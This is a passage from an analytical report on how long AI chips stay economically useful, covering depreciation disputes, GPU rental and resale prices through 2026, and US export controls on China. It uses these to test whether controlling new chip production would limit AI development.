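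That reasoning has limits. A long schedule raises reported profit immediately, and any correction comes years later, perhaps under different managers. As Cooper acknowledges, nearly every change until recently raised reported profit. Companies also did most of the lengthening before the AI boom, so they based it mostly on experience with ordinary servers. Equipment bought in the past two years is too new to have forced many corrections. Depreciation at Amazon's cloud business rose from $2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that much of the hardware is recent.

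Outsiders also can't separate AI chips from other assets in company accounts. Meta reports "servers and network assets" as a single item, worth $98 billion at cost at the end of 2025. Alphabet groups servers and network equipment with data-centre land and buildings, and discloses only that the equipment makes up about 60% of the total (accounts reproduced by edgar.tools, 2026). An average life of five years could therefore combine ordinary servers that last seven years with AI chips that last three. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), the large cloud companies don't split their revenue and profit between AI and other services either.

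A depreciation schedule also doesn't determine when a company switches a machine off. Amazon retired some equipment before its schedule ended. Google Cloud, by contrast, withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, according to Zeoli, nine years after the launch date he gives for the chip. The accounts may still push an undecided manager toward keeping old chips running, because retiring a chip with a high book value produces a visible loss, while a fully depreciated chip brings in revenue with no depreciation against it.

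### What three or six years would mean for control

The dispute matters to the claim about new production because it bears on how quickly the existing stock would go out of use. Suppose all production had stopped at the start of 2026 and owners switched off every chip at exactly the same age. With the mix of ages from the last section, the following share of the world's computing power would remain:

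| Time since the halt | 2-year life | 3-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 70% | 99% |
| 3 years | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 4 years | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 5 years | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 6 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If chips last six years, a government that controlled only new chips would leave almost all existing computing power in use for four years, far longer than the claim assumes. The claim would look much stronger if Burry is right, because the existing chips would be out of use in two or three years.

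But Burry's figure is for how often owners need to replace hardware while better chips keep arriving. After a general halt, the stock would not necessarily disappear in three years, and chips could stay useful for longer than a six-year depreciation schedule.

Burry's figure applies better to selective denial, especially if the country cut off from new chips has to sell computing at world prices. But if the world's computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, that growth alone would eliminate nearly all of the country's share within three years. Whether its chips last three years or six therefore has little effect on its chance of keeping up with the leaders, though it matters a great deal for whether the country can still train a model of some fixed capability in year five.

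### Write-downs and new owners

If Burry's view prevailed, companies might have to write off much of the value of their chips. This would change their accounts but not how fast the chips run. For example, a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3, with 16,384 H100s bought for $30,000 each, would cost $492 million. Two years into a six-year depreciation schedule, its book value would be $328 million. If the owner then wrote the chips down to $10,000 each, it would report a loss of $164 million.

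The owner might then sell the cluster, or go bankrupt and leave its creditors to sell it. A buyer who paid $10,000 a chip would get the same computing power for a third of the original price. The sale would change who controls the cluster without shortening its life.

Kshirsagar doubts that cheap old chips would help newcomers much. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, when 47 local carriers went bankrupt, others could buy fibre-optic cable at a fraction of its cost and use it for decades. He argues that three-year-old chips, by contrast, would not let a new company compete with incumbents that run the latest generation. His argument seems right for a company selling AI services at market prices, but it is much less convincing for a government or criminal group that wants one particular capability and doesn't need to make a profit. It also fails during a general halt, when the incumbents'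 chips are getting old too. If a government chose to leave existing chips alone, a wave of write-downs might spread them among many more owners, some of them abroad.

Write-downs could also slow the production of new chips. Carpinelli and colleagues list short reinvestment cycles, along with uncertain demand for AI, among the medium-term risks to the American economy. A company whose chips last three years has to replace a third of them every year to keep its computing power constant, compared with a sixth if they last six years. If investors stopped funding these replacements, manufacturers would make fewer new chips, the price of computing would fall more slowly, and the written-down chips would stay worth running for longer.

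## Market prices for renting and reselling old chips

Rents are the most direct evidence of a chip's economic life, because an owner should retire a chip when its rental income falls to its running cost. They are also what customers pay today, whereas depreciation schedules are forecasts. The H100's rent fell for two and a half years after early 2023, as expected when better chips came out. It rose in 2026, even though most spending on new chips had already moved to Blackwell.

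### How companies measure rents

AI chips have no central exchange, and most customers rent them under private contracts, so several companies estimate market rental prices. Much of their data comes from "neoclouds", firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips.

SemiAnalysis measures GPU rental prices in two ways. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index based on prices collected every hour from clouds, marketplaces and brokers. The index averages one price from each provider, giving the largest clouds more weight. SemiAnalysis discards implausible jumps and fills short gaps with the provider's last price. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes the other measure, a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and buyers about the price of a one-year H100 contract. The published range covers the middle half of the answers.

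Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, publishes hourly rents for each type of chip, and the prediction market Kalshi uses them to settle bets. Silicon Data publishes daily indexes, with separate H100 figures for neoclouds and large clouds.

All three companies have a commercial interest in this market. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data and helps AI developers find chips to rent. Silicon Data's products include price forecasts and estimates of resale value, according to the page for its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. The company's chief executive also runs a marketplace for GPU contracts and refurbished GPUs, as she explains in WEKA's *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale*. A broker gains when buyers feel rushed, so SemiAnalysis's colourful accounts of desperate customers deserve more caution than its price series.

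Reported rental prices often depend more on the type of rental than on who measured them. Providers seldom change their prices for "on-demand" chips, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, so when demand rises, these chips sell out before their price rises. Between November 2025 and March 2026, on-demand H100s sold out and the price of one-year contracts rose by 36%. The composite index stayed at about $2.80 an hour for an H100 over the same period, so it did not show the shortage.

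### The H100 since 2023

The H100 was scarce from the start. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* recounts how short-term rents rose from about $4.70 an hour to over $8 as start-ups rushed to train models. At $4.70, an owner could recover the purchase price in under 18 months. Customers who committed for a year paid much less, as SemiAnalysis's figures show:

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contract, per hour |
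|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The composite index fell by about 34% a year between late 2023 and October 2025, almost exactly what we would expect if rents followed the 49% yearly improvement in price-performance. But the index began near the peak of a shortage, so some of the decline came from the shortage ending. The midpoint of the one-year range fell by only 21% a year, from $3.05 to $1.70. At that pace, a chip that costs 20% of its initial rent to run would be worth running for almost seven years instead of four.

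In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that one H100 rental had become 88% cheaper in 20 months, and forecast a wider fall. But prices for one-year contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If they had fallen as fast as price-performance improved since early 2023, an H100 would have rented for about $0.92 an hour by April 2026. The midpoint of actual prices was $2.40, roughly four times the $0.61 at which the owner in the earlier example would retire the chip.

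The midpoint of H100 rents in April was slightly higher than two years before, but still a fifth lower than in early 2023. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) therefore went too far in describing rents as higher than "several years ago".

### The rest of 2026

Rents for other chips rose too, though not steadily. The A100 figure below comes from Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. Ornn's summer prices for the other chips appeared in a Korean news report (정 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*) and a Chinese one (潇湘 2026, *英伟达突然不香了？*). The December figures come from a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article (Сизов 2026, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*).

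| Chip | Index | Period | Rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ornn | 1 March to 1 September 2026 | – | +20% |
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | +38% |
| H100 | Ornn | Early August to 7 September 2026 | $2.69 to $3.28 | +22% |
| B200 | Ornn | 30 May to about 20 June 2026 | $6.11 to $4.22 | −31% |
| B200 | Ornn | Early September to early December 2026 | $6.38 to $8.92 | +40% |
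| B200 | SemiAnalysis | Early September to early December 2026 | $5.52 to $6.62 | +20% |

Ornn's price for the H200 was $4.56 on 7 September. The B200's price fell in June but later more than recovered, so a few weeks of prices can prove little. Prices also differ between indexes. In December, Ornn's price for a B200 was a third higher than SemiAnalysis's. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a similar gap in mid-October, when completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53.

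AI shares fell sharply in November, and reports of spare chips followed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwells from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said some start-ups may have committed to more servers than they could use.

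The indexes had barely reacted by early December. Ornn recorded a single small dip in on-demand rents after new American rules stopped Chinese customers from renting advanced chips remotely. SpaceX's price, even after the reduction, was above every index price for a B200. One neocloud's chief executive told TechCrunch that about a gigawatt of computing might return to the market as providers dropped Chinese customers, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. There is less evidence for older chips, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) recorded gains for both the H100 and the H200 in the week to 28 November.

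### CoreWeave's contract and Huang's remark

In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* also quotes him saying that older chips rented "at or above where it was years ago". He had told CNBC in November 2025 that when one contract for a batch of H100s ended, the batch was immediately rented again at 95% of the original price. That batch can't have been typical, because rents for one-year contracts were then close to their lowest. But a customer who commits to A100s until 2029 must expect to use them.

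Ornn's estimates of long-term rents are consistent with the CoreWeave contract. In August, Ornn estimated that the hourly rent on a five-year A100 contract was 80% of the hourly rent on a one-month contract, compared with 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200. These figures imply that in the fourth and fifth years, the A100 would rent for 74% of its current level and the B200 for 31%. The estimates suggest that a chip can lose most of its value early and then keep the rest for years, though they come from Ornn's analysts and nobody has offered to trade at these prices.

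At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2025, Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, you couldn't give Hopper chips away. He had just compared the two generations at equal power, where Blackwell's advantage is large, and he acknowledged that Hopper would still suit some customers. Blackwell did ship in volume, and a year later Hopper rents were rising.

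정 reported that by September 2026 Huang was describing Nvidia's computing as a durable, productive asset in high demand among renters. Both remarks served Nvidia's interests at the time. In 2025 it wanted customers to buy Blackwell. According to Сизов, by late 2026 it had committed up to $118 billion to supporting its data-centre customers. Lenders to those customers needed to believe that the chips would keep earning money.

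### The case for three years

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates estimated that an H100 earned $36,000 in profit in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth (Tully 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, Fortune). He concluded that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years.

Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. That is a reasonable test of whether buying the chip was a good investment, but not of when to switch it off. Spreading an H100's 2023 price of $30,000 over five years gives depreciation of $6,000 a year. If Brightman's costs include depreciation on that scale, a chip losing $4,400 a year still earns more than it costs to run.

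The estimate also fits poorly with rental prices. To make $36,000 a year, an H100 would have to rent for $4.11 an hour around the clock, even with no costs, and one-year contracts never paid that much. Short-term rentals did, so Brightman's second-year figure probably reflects the shortage of 2023 and 2024, which makes the later decline look steeper than most owners would have seen.

A chip bought in early 2023 was in its fourth year in 2026. Rented full-time at October's price of $2.74 an hour, it would bring in about $24,000 a year. After $5,700 for running costs (the high figure from the earlier example), $6,000 for depreciation and $3,000 for interest, the owner would make a profit of more than $9,000. The owner would still make a small profit if customers rented the chip only 70% of the time. Rented full-time at $1.70, the price a year earlier, the chip would barely break even, so Brightman's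 view was much easier to defend before the shortage.

In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar argued that the second-hand market was too small to absorb one generation of chips before the next arrived. He was responding to Nvidia, which had answered doubts about the lifespan of its chips by saying that owners could resell them for less demanding work. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and most businesses that might want an old chip rent computing instead. A buyer also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that have old chips to sell.

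As evidence, Kshirsagar cited Silicon Data's rents for 17 December 2025: $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100. He wrote that these covered little more than operating costs. But $2.10 an hour comes to $18,400 a year, more than three times the high estimate of running costs used above. He also expected H100s in power-constrained data centres to become uneconomic at any rent once Blackwell was widely available. Blackwell already accounted for most new spending by then, yet rents for both older chips rose over the following months.

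His doubts about resale are harder to test. Rental indexes don't measure second-hand prices, and public data on actual sales are scarce. Many large owners also kept their old chips because of the shortage, so the resale market was never flooded with them. If developers all tried to sell at once, prices could fall as far as he expects, even if the chips were still worth running for their buyers.

### Why rents rose

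Demand for inference grew faster than most people expected. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the growth to AI agents and tools that generate images and video. It also found that H100s could still offer the best value for some training. AI developers renewed contracts on their existing H100 clusters, sometimes for another four years, so those chips never came back onto the market. Some renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

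Manufacturers could not respond quickly, partly because TSMC and the major memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS. High-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose more than sixfold in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters.

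CNAS reports that Meta extended the planned lifetime of some older data centres because it could not buy new servers fast enough to keep up with demand.

Better software and smaller models helped as well. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, on whatever hardware is cheapest. Ornn compared the cost of renting chips to run gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. With the chips fully used, a million tokens of output cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. For an older model that uses all its parameters for each token, the B200 was clearly cheapest.

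The A100 and H100 figures for gpt-oss-120b come from different software set-ups, so the A100's lead over the H100 may be smaller than it looks. Ornn acknowledges that it has not shown that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 rents, but demand for A100s did increase. Between March and September, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, while the number listed grew by 13%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100s, at higher prices.

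Chip rents can't outpace customers' willingness to pay for AI forever. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, pointed out that token prices fell during 2026 while rents rose. Better software can explain part of this, because a chip that produces more tokens an hour can earn a higher rent even if each token sells for less. But Phillips also found that growth in spending on AI had slowed sharply, and that the heaviest users were cutting back the most. If that continues, companies that rent chips to sell tokens will eventually have to pay less per chip or rent fewer chips.

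### When power is the scarce input

A shortage of power can shorten an old chip's life, as the economic models predict, and 2026 rents can be used to estimate roughly when. An operator with one megawatt for its chips could run about 1,430 H100s at 700 watts each, or 1,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each. At Ornn's rents in early September, the H100s would earn about $41 million a year and the B200s about $59 million.

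Ornn estimated that a B200 could pay for itself in about nine months at December's rent, which implies a purchase price of roughly $59,000. Spread over five years, the price of a thousand B200s would be about $12 million a year before interest. If September's rents lasted, replacing the H100s would add $18 million a year in rental income, more than enough to cover that cost. But Ornn estimates that long contracts rent for only a fraction of the short-term price. If rents averaged that fraction over the five years, replacement would add only about $7 million a year, and the operator would do better to keep its old chips.

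That calculation assumes that the operator can get B200s, which is far from certain when chips are scarce too. Power shortages can also protect old chips from competition by delaying the data centres that would house new ones. Many older buildings can't power or cool a GB300 rack. Tom's Hardware cites limited power and older infrastructure as reasons CoreWeave's A100s remain profitable.

### From a shortage to a production limit

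When manufacturers could not make enough new chips in 2026, old chips gained value, as economic models predict for a limit on production. In one way, 2026 was a harder test of that prediction than a complete halt would be, because better chips were still arriving in large numbers and putting downward pressure on rents for old ones. Scarcity outweighed that pressure, which would be absent during a halt.

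But a boom in demand is imperfect evidence of how a cap on chip production would affect rents. Production was still growing quickly in 2026, and rents rose only because demand grew faster. A government that capped production might also restrict what developers could do with existing chips, or might act after an accident that frightened customers away. Developers also pay for much of their computing with money raised from investors on the promise of better models. If a cap made that promise less credible, investment and rents could both fall even as new chips became scarce. On the other hand, better AI software might make existing chips so useful that developers would bid rents up much further.

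A halt would also change buyers' expectations. In 2026, nearly everyone expected more and better chips to follow, so customers would not commit to shortage prices for long. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that customers paid between a quarter and just under half as much per megawatt on contracts of five years or more as on contracts of a few months. If buyers believed that a halt would last, this discount should shrink, because older chips would have no better successors. If they expected the halt to end soon, the discount could remain.

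After the 2023 shortage, rents fell for years as production caught up. A lasting production limit would prevent that recovery in supply and make old chips expensive to gather in one place. At $2.74 an hour per chip, renting as many H100s as Meta used to train Llama 3 would cost about $390 million a year, compared with about $240 million at October 2025 rents. A production limit could therefore keep old chips in use for longer while making it harder for a newcomer to assemble a large cluster from them.

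## Export controls on China as a test of the claim

Since October 2022 the United States has kept its fastest AI chips from China, while other countries have bought more of them every year. This is the only large real-world case of selective denial. If the claim is right, China's chips should have aged and become a smaller share of the world's computing power, computing there should have become more expensive, and Chinese developers should have fallen steadily further behind. China's share of new chips has shrunk, and computing there has become much more expensive. But by early 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models had not steadily widened.

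### The rules since 2022

The first rule required an export licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 for speed and could exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The Commerce Department calculates the speed score much as Epoch AI does, by multiplying peak operations per second (in trillions) by bit width. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, were essentially the A100 and H100 with slower links.

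In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about links, which ended unlicensed sales of both chips. It also limited speed per square millimetre to stop companies from getting around the rule with many small, fast chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 is just below another threshold of 2,400.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In December, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could have the much faster H200. The January 2026 rule lets officials judge each application separately. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the chips are also subject to a 25% tariff, because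 they must enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest chips that China could buy with Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip in their data:

| Period | Fastest Nvidia data-centre chip available to China | B300's speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 (from March 2023) | 3.54 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 23.6 |
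| From July 2025, with a licence | H20 | 23.6 |
| From January 2026, with a licence | H200 | 3.54 |

The B300 came out in 2025, so these multiples don't describe the gap when each rule began. In 2023 the H800 had the same peak speed as the H100, and the gap opened only when Nvidia started selling Blackwell chips elsewhere. The multiples also appear to use the B300's 4-bit speed, but the older chips have no 4-bit hardware. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is about 2.4 times as fast as the H200 and 16 times as fast as the H20.

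Heim expected the controls to become more effective every year, which makes sense if the limit stays fixed while chips improve. But Washington has moved the limit. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that Trump has spoken of allowing Blackwell sales to China within two or three years, once a newer generation is out. If the limit stays a fixed number of years behind the newest chips, China's hardware does too.

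### Approvals and deliveries

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

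By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials told developers that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. They still had to keep most of their US allowance outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

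In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough to buy about 92,000 H200s at Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted the other chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

The remaining routes then narrowed quickly. On 16 November the Commerce Department barred Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. A day later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, though CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* noted growing scrutiny of Nvidia's sales there. At the end of 2026, American rules still allowed licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia planned none.

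### China's share of the world's computing power

Nvidia's revenue roughly shows how far China's share of new chips has fallen. In late 2023 Kress, then finance chief, said that China and the other countries affected by the new rules had recently provided 20 to 25% of data-centre revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, of which licensed sales to China made up 2.2%. The 2.2% leaves out smuggled chips and weaker ones that need no licence, so the true fall was smaller.

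China's share of the stock fell much more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put it at about 15% of the capacity of large AI clusters in March 2025, compared with 75% for the United States. If China had held 15% in October 2022 and then received no more chips, growth elsewhere would have cut its share to about 1% by March 2025. China evidently kept acquiring chips in large numbers for more than two years after the first rule.

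*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. China was further behind in total computing speed than in chip count. Its projected total consisted of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei chips. Even if each A800, H800 and Huawei chip counts as a full H100, and each H20 as 0.15 of one, the total is about 3 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total for early 2026.

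A fifth is probably much too high. The projection assumed that H20 sales would continue through 2025, and its figure for Huawei looks too high. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But CSIS left out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### Prices in China

The price of computing in China strongly supports the claim. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a Chinese buyer at that price gets about as much computing per dollar as an American buyer did four years earlier. However, smuggled servers are scarce, so their prices are higher than what the average Chinese developer pays.

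Old chips became more expensive too. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June 2026, and that some buyers had adapted gaming GPUs for AI work. By the end of October, sellers wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. By Ferreira's figures, an American company would have paid less for a B300 server.

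Part of the increase in Chinese server prices came from the worldwide shortage. But Ornn's A100 rents rose by only 20% between March and September 2026, so the shortage alone can hardly explain why server prices in China tripled. Losing access to new chips seems to have made old ones more valuable there, as the economic models predict for a country whose companies can't easily buy computing elsewhere. Export controls should raise prices in this way, but the high prices still count against the simple idea that old chips soon become worthless.

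The November rule on remote access is a small further test. According to 方, B300 rental prices in China had risen by nearly 10% since the middle of the month. In the United States they had fallen by about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. We would expect prices in the two markets to diverge like this if Chinese companies could no longer rent abroad, but two weeks of prices are weak evidence, especially during a fall in AI shares.

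### What Chinese developers use

Several of China's best-known models were trained on chips that the United States had already banned from export to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Moonshot AI also used H800s for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, 21 months after the rule that ended H800 sales to China. Chinese developers have therefore trained strong models on an existing stock of chips, which later controls on new chips did not affect.

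Switching to Chinese hardware has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. It still used Huawei's chips for inference.

Chinese developers say the shortage holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Its paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge partly to less computing power for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%.

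Tencent's statements show how much a stockpile can help. In May 2025 it said it had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. By November it was spending less than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Such remarks should be read with some caution, since a company may want to reassure investors or persuade officials to relax the rules. But Lin's complaint is consistent with the high prices, and it concerns the computing power left for experiments, which is not included in a count of the chips used in one training run.

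### Huawei's output

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, is only slightly less powerful than Nvidia's H200, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Huawei's main problem is quantity. They cite estimates that its production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2% in 2027. That percentage can fall even if Huawei increases its output, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

Chinese fabs cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so making advanced circuits takes them more steps and produces more faulty chips. They are also limited by memory, because American rules generally allow exports of HBM2, an old type of stacked memory, but restrict newer types. Chinese manufacturers planned to ship HBM3 by 2026, while Nvidia's Rubin already uses HBM4. China can also make less alone than Huawei's past output would suggest, because TSMC produced many of the processor dies for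 an intermediary before stopping in 2024.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system had 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but used about four times as much electricity. China has enough power to tolerate the extra electricity use, but the system also needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei is short of chips.

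Denying chips to China also gives Huawei customers. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. CSET warned of this when it recommended controlling chipmaking equipment before chips. If Chinese production eventually catches up, the United States and its allies will no longer control nearly all new production, and the claim will fail at premise 4, no matter how quickly old chips age.

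### The gap between models

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The gap moved up and down but did not steadily grow. The estimate combines results from many benchmarks but covers only published models, so the gap would be larger if American companies had stronger models that they kept to themselves.

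A seven-month delay is compatible with a large disadvantage in hardware. If training compute at the frontier doubles every six months, the leaders use about 2.2 times as much computing power as a developer seven months behind, and that ratio stays constant as long as the delay does. China's total computing power is further behind than that, but it can still support strong models if a few developers concentrate their chips on training. Chinese developers can also learn from American work. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of using millions of exchanges with its Claude models to train their own.

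CSIS's argument centres on the need to concentrate chips in increasingly large training runs. It judges that China had enough chips to match the largest American runs of the time, which used around 100,000 GPUs, and might keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. If the trend continues, a single model will need millions of GPUs by 2030, and CSIS expects China's mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to fall short.

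If that is right, controls may have little visible effect for years, then a large one once the leaders' clusters outgrow what any Chinese developer can assemble. The steady average gap since 2023 doesn't refute the claim, but counts against the version in which developers fall far behind the frontier within two or three years. The H800 came out in March 2023, so it won't reach Epoch AI's median frontier-training life of 3.9 years until early 2027.

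### The dispute over selling older chips

Officials who want to sell older chips argue that the United States keeps its lead as long as it withholds the best ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales in 2025 by calling the chip Nvidia's fourth best. He also wanted Chinese developers to remain dependent on American technology. Sales to China take customers from Huawei, and developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. The Chinese government seems to take the argument about dependence seriously, since it has restricted imports of chips that Chinese companies want.

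Opponents reply that a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Allowing the H200 instead of the H20 raised the speed of the best chip available to China almost sevenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change also doubled the computing speed a Chinese buyer could get for the same money, and think it could help China build and run large, advanced models.

How well a larger number of older chips can replace newer ones depends on the workload. The table gives the number of older chips needed to match 100,000 B300s. The prices follow from Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for speed per dollar, and the power figures assume 1,100 watts for a B300, 700 for an H200 and 400 for an H20.

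| Measure to match | Older chip | Number needed | Cost relative to the B300s | Power relative to the B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, with 4-bit numbers on the B300 | H200 | 354,000 | 2.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Peak speed, with 4-bit numbers on the B300 | H20 | 2.36 million | 5.2 times | 8.6 times |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | H200 | 236,000 | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | H20 | 1.57 million | 3.4 times | 5.7 times |
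| Memory bandwidth | H200 | 167,000 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Memory bandwidth | H20 | 200,000 | 0.4 times | 0.7 times |

The H20 is a very poor substitute for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed. The H200 is a plausible one for a buyer with enough money and electricity. But at the rate of interruptions in Meta's later paper, a job on 236,000 chips would stop about every 21 minutes, compared with about every 50 minutes for a job on 100,000 chips.

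Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed heavily but left it with half the memory bandwidth of the later B300. Bandwidth often limits how fast chips generate text, so for that task 200,000 H20s could in principle match 100,000 B300s at less than half the price and with less power. But H20s lack the fast links of a 72-chip rack, so they would be competitive mainly at slower work.

Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, trains models at most twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra and has 2.8 times its memory bandwidth. Matching 100,000 Rubins for training with 8-bit numbers would therefore take up to about 470,000 H200s or 3.1 million H20s. For work limited by memory bandwidth, it would take about the same number of H200s, or about 560,000 H20s.

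Chinese companies have already tried to make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne's November report. The card is a weaker Nvidia product that meets the export rules. If each card scores below the 4,800 limit, 3 million of them have at most the peak speed of 900,000 H100s. For the same money, an American company could have bought about 1.3 million H200s at Epoch AI's 2025 price. The cards suit inference better than large training runs because their memory and links are slower than those of data-centre chips.

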